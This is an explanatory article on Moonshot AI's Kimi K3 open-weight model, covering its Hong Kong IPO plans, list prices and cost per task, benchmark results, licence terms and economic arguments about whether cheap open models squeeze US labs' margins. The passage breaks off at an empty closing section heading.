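# Kimi K3 and the argument that cheap Chinese open-weight models squeeze US labs' margins

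## Kimi K3, Moonshot's share sale and the argument about margins

Kimi K3 is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 outperformed it overall. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models but don't let customers download them. Moonshot let anyone download K3, and charged less than the American companies for access to the copy it ran itself. At the launch, a number of journalists and investors took this as a sign that the most capable AI models were becoming a commodity, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and other American labs would lose much of their ability to charge a premium. Commentators returned to parts of this argument in September, when Moonshot reportedly applied to sell shares in Hong Kong.

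Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after Yang's favorite Pink Floyd album, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews. Its backers include the Chinese internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan. Moonshot calls both its chatbot and its models Kimi. According to Fortune (2026), versions before K3 had already won users in Silicon Valley by writing good code for less money than Claude, and in March the American company Cursor acknowledged that its coding agent Composer 2 ran on Kimi 2.5.

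Moonshot put K3 on its own paid service on 16 July. The downloadable version followed on 27 July, the date Moonshot had given at launch, as reported in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Technology shares fell around the world that week. American technology shares had also dropped sharply in January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap downloadable model that could work through problems step by step.

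### The share sale

At the start of 2026 Moonshot had no plan to list soon. SiliconANGLE (2026) put its valuation at $4.3 billion and reported that Yang had told employees in a letter that there was no rush. Two Chinese competitors, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, then went public in Hong Kong in January. Their experience afterwards made a listing look more useful because, as KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* explains, a listed company can raise money from the market repeatedly. In July Z.ai raised about $4 billion by issuing new shares equal to only 4.25% of its enlarged capital. K3 then gave Moonshot something to show investors, and within days of the launch the company told its shareholders that it might list within six months.

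The Chinese business outlet LatePost first reported the filing on Wednesday, 2 September, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Moonshot said it had no comment and nothing to disclose, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), and in August it had called a similar rumour untrue. Moonshot wanted to raise about $3 billion, according to the financial news service IFR, cited in The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* (2026). At the same time, Moonshot was seeking private money at a valuation of about $50 billion before the new investment, more than eleven times its January valuation.

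A confidential filing keeps a company's draft prospectus, including its accounts, out of public view until a later stage. The prospectus would be the natural place to check whether selling access to an open model makes money. The September coverage was based on unnamed sources instead.

The plan has since changed. On 10 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that the company was considering a second listing in Shanghai. According to the latest reports, from early October, Moonshot is aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. The sale might raise as much as $5 billion, according to Kitson (2026) in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*. But Chinese agencies had reportedly opened data-security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, and the date and amount could still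 change.

### Weights, tokens and margins

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, under a licence that may set conditions. Journalists often call such models "open source", although strictly that term requires more than the weights. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker or the maker's chosen partners.

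Prices depend on how many companies can sell a model. A company that runs a model on its own or rented chips and sells access to it is called a host. Several hosts can offer the same open-weight model and undercut one another, whereas the maker of a closed model decides who sells it and on what terms. Although the weights are free to download, running a model of K3's size involves serving costs, which include a cluster of expensive chips, the power they draw and the staff who keep them running.

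Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and usually list prices in dollars per million tokens. Input tokens (what the customer sends) are cheaper than output tokens (what the model writes). At K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs six cents. Two models with the same list price can still produce very different bills, since one may write far more tokens to finish the same job.

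People in this debate often say "margin" without specifying whether they mean gross or operating margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and training new models, so a lab can have a healthy gross margin and still lose a great deal of money.

Suppose a lab takes in $100 million and spends $40 million on serving customers and $90 million on everything else. It then cuts its prices by 20%. The table shows what happens if customers use the model as much as before and if they use it twice as much.

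| | Before the cut | After the cut, same use | After the cut, double the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100m | $80m | $160m |
| Serving cost | $40m | $40m | $80m |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Research, training and other costs | $90m | $90m | $90m |
| Operating result | −$30m | −$50m | −$10m |
| Operating margin | −30% | −63% | −6% |

The gross margin drops to 50% either way, but that doesn't necessarily leave the lab worse off. If use grows by half, the lab makes the same gross profit as before the price cut, and if use doubles, it ends up closer to breaking even than it was before. Lower prices don't necessarily reduce the gross margin either, because serving costs can also fall. Had they fallen by 20% per token, the gross margin would have stayed at 60%.

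### The argument

Commoditization happens when buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable and choose on price. The commoditization argument about K3 is that it is nearly as good as the best closed models and costs less. Because its weights are public, anyone with enough chips may host it, which keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Buyers therefore move their work to K3, the argument goes, and the closed labs cut their prices to keep them, which reduces the labs' margins.

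Axios put this most bluntly the day after the launch, writing in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3's "very existence" put pressure on American labs' pricing power, meaning their ability to charge more than their costs without losing customers. Axios said it also threatened the labs' valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. In *Kimi K3's 2.8T Open Model Exposes the Fragile Economics*, Hawley (2026) asked who would pay for those data centers if a free model could match Claude and GPT. Hawley thought Anthropic was better placed than OpenAI because Anthropic sells tools to businesses, while OpenAI relies more on consumers.

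*Kimi*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes a scenario from the investor Gavin Baker in which two or three dominant labs earn margins above 90% on running their models and grow so rich that they set the prices of power, data centers and chips. Freely available weights of frontier quality would make this scenario less likely. The 90% figure is an assumption and does not come from any lab's accounts. Wing funds startups, so it has reason to welcome cheaper models.

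The fullest commentary on the filing itself is ifeng's *Kimi启动IPO，赶在市场不再按梦想定价之前* (2026), a 3 September column by the Chinese publisher Dongcha Beating. The title means roughly "Kimi starts its IPO before the market stops pricing on dreams". Its central claim is that strong models are no longer scarce. Leading labs find it increasingly hard to stay ahead of one another, ordinary users notice less difference between the best model and the third best, and a lead may now disappear within months. The price of running models also keeps falling. Agents, programs that use models to carry out whole tasks, further weaken users' loyalty to particular models, since a user who wants a task done may not care which model did it.

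But the column is about what Moonshot is worth, and its reasoning applies to Moonshot as much as to the labs in San Francisco. It argues that the $50 billion valuation will hold up only if K3's abilities don't lose much of their value within half a year to open models, price wars and newer technology. It also separates independent labs from the giants. Alibaba can afford to give its Qwen models away or cut their prices because they bring customers to its cloud business, and ByteDance has advertising income. A company whose only business is its models has no other income to cover losses. If that is right, a price war would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which can pay for its models out of search advertising.

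The same column also includes evidence against commoditization. In the first quarter of 2026 Zhipu, a Chinese lab, raised the prices it charges developers by 83%, and their use of its models grew by 400%. If buyers saw models as interchangeable, such a large price increase should have driven them to competitors. The evidence is limited, since it covers one company in one quarter when demand was growing quickly.

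The July coverage's evidence on whether buyers switch was mostly testimony. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were too expensive. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. An unnamed investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic.

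That last forecast is about the share of queries, and the closed labs' share of spending could be much larger. If each of the remaining 5% cost 50 times as much as a routine query, Krikorian's upper figure, the closed labs would still collect nearly three quarters of the money.

Other parts of the argument looked weak from the start. Axios pointed out on launch day that K3 was not the bargain people had come to expect from Chinese labs, and Wing noted that it cost more than three times as much as its predecessor. It is also unclear whether the claim that anyone may host K3 applies to the biggest cloud companies. Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue in return for hosting K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Cloud companies would be unlikely to discuss such terms if they could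 take the weights and keep all the income. The source of K3's quality is also disputed. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, the cheap models depend in part on the expensive ones, and the Chinese labs may find it easier to follow the leading labs than to overtake them.

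The main counterargument is that labs can keep charging a premium for the best closed models, because buyers will pay extra to have their hardest work done well and the labs keep releasing stronger models. On this view, demand for AI also grows faster than prices fall, so the labs can earn more in total even while earning less per token.

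## What Kimi K3 costs and how well it performs

The argument depends on K3 being cheap. K3 is cheap compared with some models but not others, and the comparison also changes if one counts the cost of a finished job instead of the price of a token.

### List prices

At launch, Moonshot AI charged a tenth of K3's normal input price for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse, according to the company's *Flagship Model Kimi K3 Pricing*. The table compares K3's prices with those of four other models at the time, in dollars per million tokens, using figures from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

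| Model | Maker | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | $0.95 | $0.16 | $4.00 |

K3's prices were 30% of Fable 5's and 50 to 60% of those for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest GPT-5.6 model. K3 had the same prices as Sonnet 5, a mid-range Anthropic model that performed worse.

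K3 was expensive compared with other Chinese models, including its predecessor K2.6. Fortune gave output prices of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 also costs far more than the typical large open-weight model. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis gives medians of $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output on its page *Kimi K3*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on the stock market's response to the R1 and K3 launches, concludes that K3, unlike R1, "was not priced as a discount substitute".

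### Cost per task

Token use matters most with agents. An agent works in many turns and sends the model the full history at each one. Most of that text is the same as on the previous turn, so the price of cached input strongly affects the total cost. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache.

Take an agent's job with 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens. At launch prices it would cost:

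| | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million cached input tokens | $0.54 | $0.90 | $1.80 |
| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.60 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $0.75 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | $1.89 | $3.40 | $6.30 |

Without caching, the same job would cost $6.75 on K3, more than Fable 5 charges with it.

The example also assumes that all three models use the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. K3 stays cheaper than Fable 5 until it uses 3.3 times as many tokens. For this job, it stays cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol only until it uses 1.8 times as many.

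Artificial Analysis runs each model through the tests in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, and calculates the cost from the model's actual usage and list prices. It then divides each test's cost by the number of tasks and weights the results as the index does, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The table shows costs and scores around K3's launch, most of them from Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5's cost and the higher of the two figures for GLM-5.2 come from *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

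| Model | Average cost per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.75 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 | 56 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 to $0.47 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | 44 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5, roughly in line with their list prices. But it was only 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though its tokens cost 40 to 50% less, so it must have used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. A buyer already using GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have saved little by switching.

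The saving could disappear on longer tasks. In AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, models work on realistic office projects with thousands of input files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. K3 ranked second to Fable 5 for quality, but it cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It averaged 83 turns per task, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

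Output made up a small part of that bill, since K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, or $1.80 at list price. The other $8.77 or so must have gone on input, presumably in large part to reread the same files and history at each turn. By contrast, K3's 132 million output tokens account for about four fifths of the cost of the full index run at launch, which was $2,437 according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. So a company can't work out its own costs from the index alone and would have to try K3 on its own work.

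By September K3 had also dropped off Artificial Analysis's list of models that no other model beats on both score and cost per task. After the index was updated on 4 September, the models on that list all came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A buyer comparing only score and cost could therefore find another model at least as good as K3.

### What the design does to the cost

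K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's technical description of the model, 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%, are active for each token. K3 therefore needs far less computation than its size suggests.

K3 still needs a lot of hardware to run. It has about three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's R1, which had 37 billion. A host must also keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts. Moonshot stores the weights at only about four bits each, but they still take up around 1.4 terabytes.

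K3 also needs less computation and memory for long inputs. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one, a process called attention, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. About three quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that in an experimental model from 2025, this method cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast with inputs of a million tokens. The gains are smaller for short texts. This method may help explain why Moonshot charges the same price per token however long the input is.

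### Results at launch

Moonshot AI published results on dozens of tests, some of which it ran itself and others it took from outside testers. The table shows a selection. Most scores are percentages, but the two marked Elo are ratings that rise when judges prefer a model's work to another model's.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Who tested K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
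| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | Moonshot |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | Moonshot |
| SWE-Marathon (long coding jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | Moonshot |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, Elo) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1354 | Artificial Analysis |
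| Finance Agent v2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 | 53.9 | Vals AI |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 | Vals AI |

The outside results broadly support Moonshot's claim that K3 trailed only the two leading models. The DeepSWE score is also well supported, since K3 got 67.3 on the test's official leaderboard, which ran the model with different software.

Some of Moonshot's own comparisons are weaker evidence. For most coding tests, it ran K3 in its own agent program, Kimi Code, while the other models used different ones. It also ran a version of SWE-Marathon adjusted for the H20 chip, while the official tasks use a different chip. On 35% of those tasks, a weaker model took over from Fable 5, which Moonshot acknowledged may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's first place on SWE-Marathon is therefore weak evidence that it is better at long coding jobs.

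Artificial Analysis also tested K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and measured 85.0%, more than three points below the score Moonshot reported. The table's scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also come from Artificial Analysis, and in its tests K3 was about level with Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5.

K3 did less well on hard science. It scored 23.4% on CritPt, a test of physics reasoning, against 28.6% for Fable 5 and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

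K3 was also more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from K2.6's 33%, but that its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%. The Decoder took this to mean that K3 makes up more answers. But the rate appears to cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. As a share of all questions, wrong answers barely changed, at about 27% for K2.6 and 28% for K3, while the share the model declined to answer fell from about 40% to 26%.

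### Third or fourth, and 57 or 44

K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index at launch, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). A picture caption in The Decoder ranked it fourth, behind Opus 4.8 as well, but this appears to be a mistake because Opus 4.8 scored 56.

K3's listed score later fell from 57 to about 44 because Artificial Analysis made the index harder in two steps in early September. First it dropped a science test that the best models had nearly maxed out and added AA-Briefcase and a test on long professional documents. A few days later it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder version 4.0, and a customer-service test with one on business software. Other models' scores also fell. In announcing the second step, Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47.

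The new Terminal-Bench accounts for about half of K3's drop. K3 scored 85.0% on the old version and 12.6% on the new one, and because the test makes up a tenth of the index, this lowered its total by about seven points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9% on the new version, although Moonshot's table had the two models within a point of each other on the old one. The old test had become too easy to separate them, so K3's closeness to the leaders in July was partly due to the choice of tests.

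Comparing scores or costs per task from different versions of the index therefore can't show whether a model has improved. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, stores the scores for each version separately for this reason. K3.1 Pro, the successor that Moonshot released in October, scored 55 at $2.11 per task on version 4.3.2. On version 5.0.1, the same model scored 46 at $3.68 per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

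### K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites Moonshot's price page, which lists $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens. At these prices, the agent's job that cost $1.89 on K3 would cost $1.26.

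Storing text in the cache may add a little to that cost, because Moonshot now charges for it separately, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists the charge for K3.1 Pro as $2 per million tokens for five minutes and $4 for an hour. But customers who can wait for their results pay 60% of the standard price.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026), updated on 27 October, still lists K3 itself at $3 and $15. Moonshot also plans to retire the whole K2 series by the end of December. Customers who chose Kimi because K2.6 cost $0.95 and $4 will then have to pay more than twice as much per token, unless they switch to another company's model or find an outside host for K2.6.

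K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so each token should cost about as much to produce. Its lower price suggests that K3's launch price was somewhat higher than it needed to be, or that Moonshot has since found cheaper ways to run the model. Moonshot could also be accepting a thinner margin to win customers.

The newer model is easier to call cheap than K3 was in July. It cost $2.11 per task, compared with $3.26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both of which scored two points lower. The comparison is approximate because the costs for those two models date from September, before small revisions to some of the tests. The newer model's list price was also half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher at the time. But OpenAI was by then selling GPT-6.1 Sol at the same list price of $2 and $10.

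## How downloadable models limit what a closed lab can charge

K3 can affect what OpenAI and Anthropic are able to charge if it does some of their customers' work well enough, at a price those labs don't control. It doesn't have to be the cheapest model, or even widely used.

### From public weights to a price limit

All hosts of an open-weight model sell the same product, so if one earns a good margin, another can undercut it. Sellers of identical products tend to keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer, which economists call Bertrand competition. The price of an open-weight model should therefore settle near its serving cost plus any licence fee. A closed lab that charges much more for similar work gives its customers a reason to switch.

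The technology analyst Ben Thompson explains in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) that a company hosting a model with free weights doesn't have to pay for the research behind it. A closed lab has to fund its research from the difference between what it charges and what it spends to serve its models. A price that keeps a host in business may therefore be too low for the lab to fund its next model.

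Thompson still expects the leading labs to be fine. A lab might produce the right answer for less than K3's hosts can if its model needs fewer tokens or it uses its chips more efficiently. It could then match their price and still earn a margin.

In October, Nick Patience (2026) argued in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". For example, if every customer of a closed lab would switch to K3 once the lab charged more than $1.14 per task, the lab could charge $1.13 and keep them all. K3 would have won no customers, but the lab could have charged more without it.

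Others have made much the same argument. In *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, Karthik Ramakrishnan (2026) wrote that open models need only give buyers "a credible right to exit". Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, borrows from the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist will keep its prices down if a competitor could enter the market cheaply. Alderson admits the fit is loose. The theory assumes that entrants have almost no sunk costs (money they can't get back if they leave), and training a frontier model costs a great deal. But the entrant could be a host instead of a lab, and a host risks much less because it can rent its chips and later give them up.

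If Patience is right, market share is a poor test of the squeeze. Open models might have a small share because buyers don't want them, or because closed labs have already cut prices to keep buyers. Telling these apart requires looking at what closed labs charge for work that open models can also do.

### How much more a better model can charge

A closed model can still cost more than an open one if it succeeds more often. How much more depends on what a failure costs the buyer, for example in staff time to find and fix the mistake:

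*Highest closed price per task = open price per task + (closed success rate − open success rate) × cost of a failure*

K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task at launch. For illustration, suppose that it succeeds on 80% of a buyer's tasks and a closed model succeeds on 90%.

| | A failure costs $20 | A failure costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| K3's price per task | $0.94 | $0.94 |
| Average cost of K3's failures (20% of tasks) | $4.00 | $0.40 |
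| Total cost per task with K3 | $4.94 | $1.34 |
| Average cost of the closed model's failures (10% of tasks) | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Most the closed model can charge per task | $2.94 | $1.14 |

The same ten-point advantage is worth $2.00 per task to the first buyer and 20 cents to the second. Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task at the time, so with these success rates it would be worth buying only if a failure cost more than $18.10, or about 18 minutes' work for someone paid $60 an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol, at $1.04 per task, would be worth buying if a failure cost more than $1.00.

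When an open and a closed model are equally good at a task, the lab can't charge more for the closed model than the open one costs. In *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, Lorica (2026) expects this to become common because open models only need to be "good enough", and compares them to Linux, the free operating system that displaced Sun's Solaris. Lorica admits to a bias toward open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) likewise concludes that either kind of model can do work that takes less than eight hours. But its comparison uses the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Two models can both meet that standard and still differ by ten percentage points in success rate, which matters a lot to a buyer who loses $20 on each failure.

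The formula also assumes that the buyer can't retry a failed task with another model. When a failure is obvious at once, as when a program doesn't pass its tests, the buyer can try K3 first and use the closed model only where K3 fails. Suppose the closed model can do everything K3 can, plus half of the tasks K3 fails. The buyer then pays $0.94 for K3 on every task, plus the closed model's price on the one task in five that K3 fails, and gets the same 90% success rate as with the closed model alone. This is cheaper than using the closed model for everything if that model costs more than about $1.18 per task, whether a failure costs $2 or $20. With Fable 5 as the closed model, the average cost per task falls from $2.75 to $1.49.

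The lab then loses four fifths of the tasks, but it may be able to charge more for the rest. The closed model succeeds on half of the tasks that K3 has already failed, so a buyer who loses $20 from each failure would pay up to $10 per attempt. Out of 100 tasks, the lab could earn up to $200 from the 20 that K3 fails, compared with less than $118 if it priced low enough to keep all 100. If a failure costs the buyer only $2, those 20 tasks bring in at most $20, and the lab earns more by keeping its price low.

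### One price for many buyers

A lab usually can't charge each buyer a different price according to what failures cost them. Economists call a market vertically differentiated when buyers agree which product is better but differ in how much more they will pay for it. In such a market, the better product can keep a premium, but when the worse product's price falls, the better product's maker loses customers and earns less from each one who stays.

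Suppose buyers' failure costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20, K3 still succeeds on 80% of tasks and the lab's model on 90%, and the lab spends $0.50 on serving each task. When K3's price is $0.94 per task, the lab earns the most by charging $1.72, and it keeps 61% of the tasks. If K3's price halves to $0.47, the lab's best price falls to about $1.49, and it keeps 49%.

So the lab cuts its price by only half as much as K3's price falls, but it also loses customers, and its gross profit falls by 35%. Patience's claim fits best where buyers are similar, because one price can then keep nearly all of them. Where buyers differ more, open models should also gain market share.

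The most a lab can charge for a given ability also falls over time. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that a fixed level of capability becomes 10 to 13 times cheaper every year. Nicolas agrees with critics that individual models are commodities, but thinks they are wrong about the labs, which can keep earning money if they stay ahead. In terms of the formula, a lab can release a model that succeeds more often and charge for the new difference.

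### What it costs to run K3

The limit comes from what hosts charge, and competition can't push that below their costs for long. The basic calculation is:

*Serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)*

The last term matters because a host pays for its chips even when customers aren't using them. If the chips are busy only half the time, each token costs the host twice as much as it would at full use.

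Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more connected chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. The benchmarks are part of the research firm's InferenceX project, which measures how many tokens different chips process per dollar. One can also rearrange the formula to calculate how much work a host's chips must do to cover their cost.

If a host uses 64 chips and pays $4 an hour for each, including power and staff, the cluster costs $256 an hour. The $4 is an assumption, not a market quote. If all the work resembles the agent's job described earlier, the host earns $1.89 per job at K3's list price. The table shows how many such jobs per hour the cluster must be able to finish at full load for the host to break even.

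| | At list price ($1.89) | At half price ($0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Always busy, no licence fee | 135 | 271 |
| Busy half the time, no licence fee | 271 | 542 |
| Busy half the time, 30% of revenue to Moonshot | 387 | 774 |

In the easiest case, 135 jobs an hour, each chip has to process about 1,200 tokens per second, nearly 90% of them from the cache. If chips cost $2 an hour instead of $4, all the numbers in the table would halve. A host with steady traffic has a large advantage over one whose chips often sit idle, which favors big cloud companies and the closed labs themselves.

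The model's size also keeps small companies from hosting it. The download is 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than four bits per parameter would require, partly because Moonshot stores some components, such as the attention layers, at higher precision. Running the 64-chip cluster all year would cost about $2.2 million under the same assumptions, so a host needs either a few million dollars or a lot of customers.

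### The Kimi K3 License

Even a company with enough chips may need Moonshot's permission. The main condition in K3's licence, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), applies to companies that sell access to models ("Model as a Service") or have an affiliate that does. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 or a model derived from it.

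The $20 million threshold counts all of the group's revenue, even if K3 brings in none of it. The technology blog Interconnected calls it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies that don't sell access to models can still run K3 for their own use without paying.

The licence for K2, Moonshot's previous generation of models, was much looser. It required companies with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in their product. Otherwise, a host could download the weights and sell access to the model without signing a contract or paying a fee.

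A commenter on K3's Hugging Face page argued that in practice every host needs permission, because the hardware costs about $1 million and no company below the threshold of $20 million in yearly revenue could afford it. That is probably too strong, since a small host could rent chips or raise money. But it couldn't grow past the threshold without signing an agreement, so it would have little effect on the price that large buyers pay.

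### Moonshot's share of the clouds' revenue

In late August, Moonshot was using the licence to seek up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3 services on their clouds, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had outlined similar terms for other major customers and had already signed agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The talks with the three American companies were at an early stage, and the two sides hadn't settled the revenue split, who could see the data or how to audit token usage.

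By the end of July, Azure customers could already get K3 through the host Fireworks AI, which was selling it on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Amazon then added K3 to Bedrock, its own service for selling access to models. Amazon's payments to Moonshot depend on how much customers use the model, according to TMTPost's 21 September report *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, whose title announces that Kimi has begun sharing revenue with overseas clouds. Moonshot made a similar arrangement with Alibaba Cloud. TMTPost didn't give the percentages.

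A 30% revenue share raises the lowest price a host can afford to charge by about 43%. The host keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so it has to charge at least $1.43 to cover $1.00 in serving costs. Moonshot doesn't pay this fee on its own service. If its serving costs are similar, it can always undercut its hosts, and it can set the fee to keep them from undercutting it by much. The price of K3 then depends partly on what Moonshot wants to charge, as it would with a closed model.

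### What hosts charge for K3

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. Willison noted that most charged the same price as Moonshot. The table adds two sellers' prices from October and November, in dollars per million tokens, and the cost of the same agent's job.

| Seller | Input | Cached input | Output | Agent's job |
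|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.89 |
| Doubleword, immediate results | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $1.89 |
| Doubleword, delayed results | $2.15 | $0.22 | $11.25 | $1.39 |
| Doubleword, results within 24 hours | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 | $0.95 |
| LLMBase | $4.00 | not listed | $18.00 | |

LLMBase passes K3 requests to whichever company runs the model, and charges more than Moonshot, perhaps because it adds a reseller's markup. Doubleword matches Moonshot's price for immediate results, but offers limited capacity for them because it mainly sells slower processing. Its discounts are for customers who can wait, so they don't show that hosts are undercutting Moonshot on the same service.

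In these figures, nobody sells K3 for immediate use below Moonshot's price, even months after the weights came out. This does little to support the claim that competition between hosts pushes the price down to serving cost. The licence fee is one likely reason. Another, at least in July, may be a shortage of chips, since a host that can sell everything it produces at $15 has no reason to charge less. Demand that month was so high that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups.

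High serving costs don't seem to explain the matching prices, because K3's list price is probably somewhat above its serving cost. Unless Doubleword sells its 24-hour service at a loss, the agent's job costs at most $0.95 to serve that way, or about $0.66 if Doubleword also gives Moonshot 30%. Immediate results may cost a good deal more to serve, since a host can fit slower jobs into hours when its chips would otherwise be idle. Moonshot's lower price for K3.1 Pro also suggests that K3's list price exceeds its serving cost.

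### What limits Moonshot's own price

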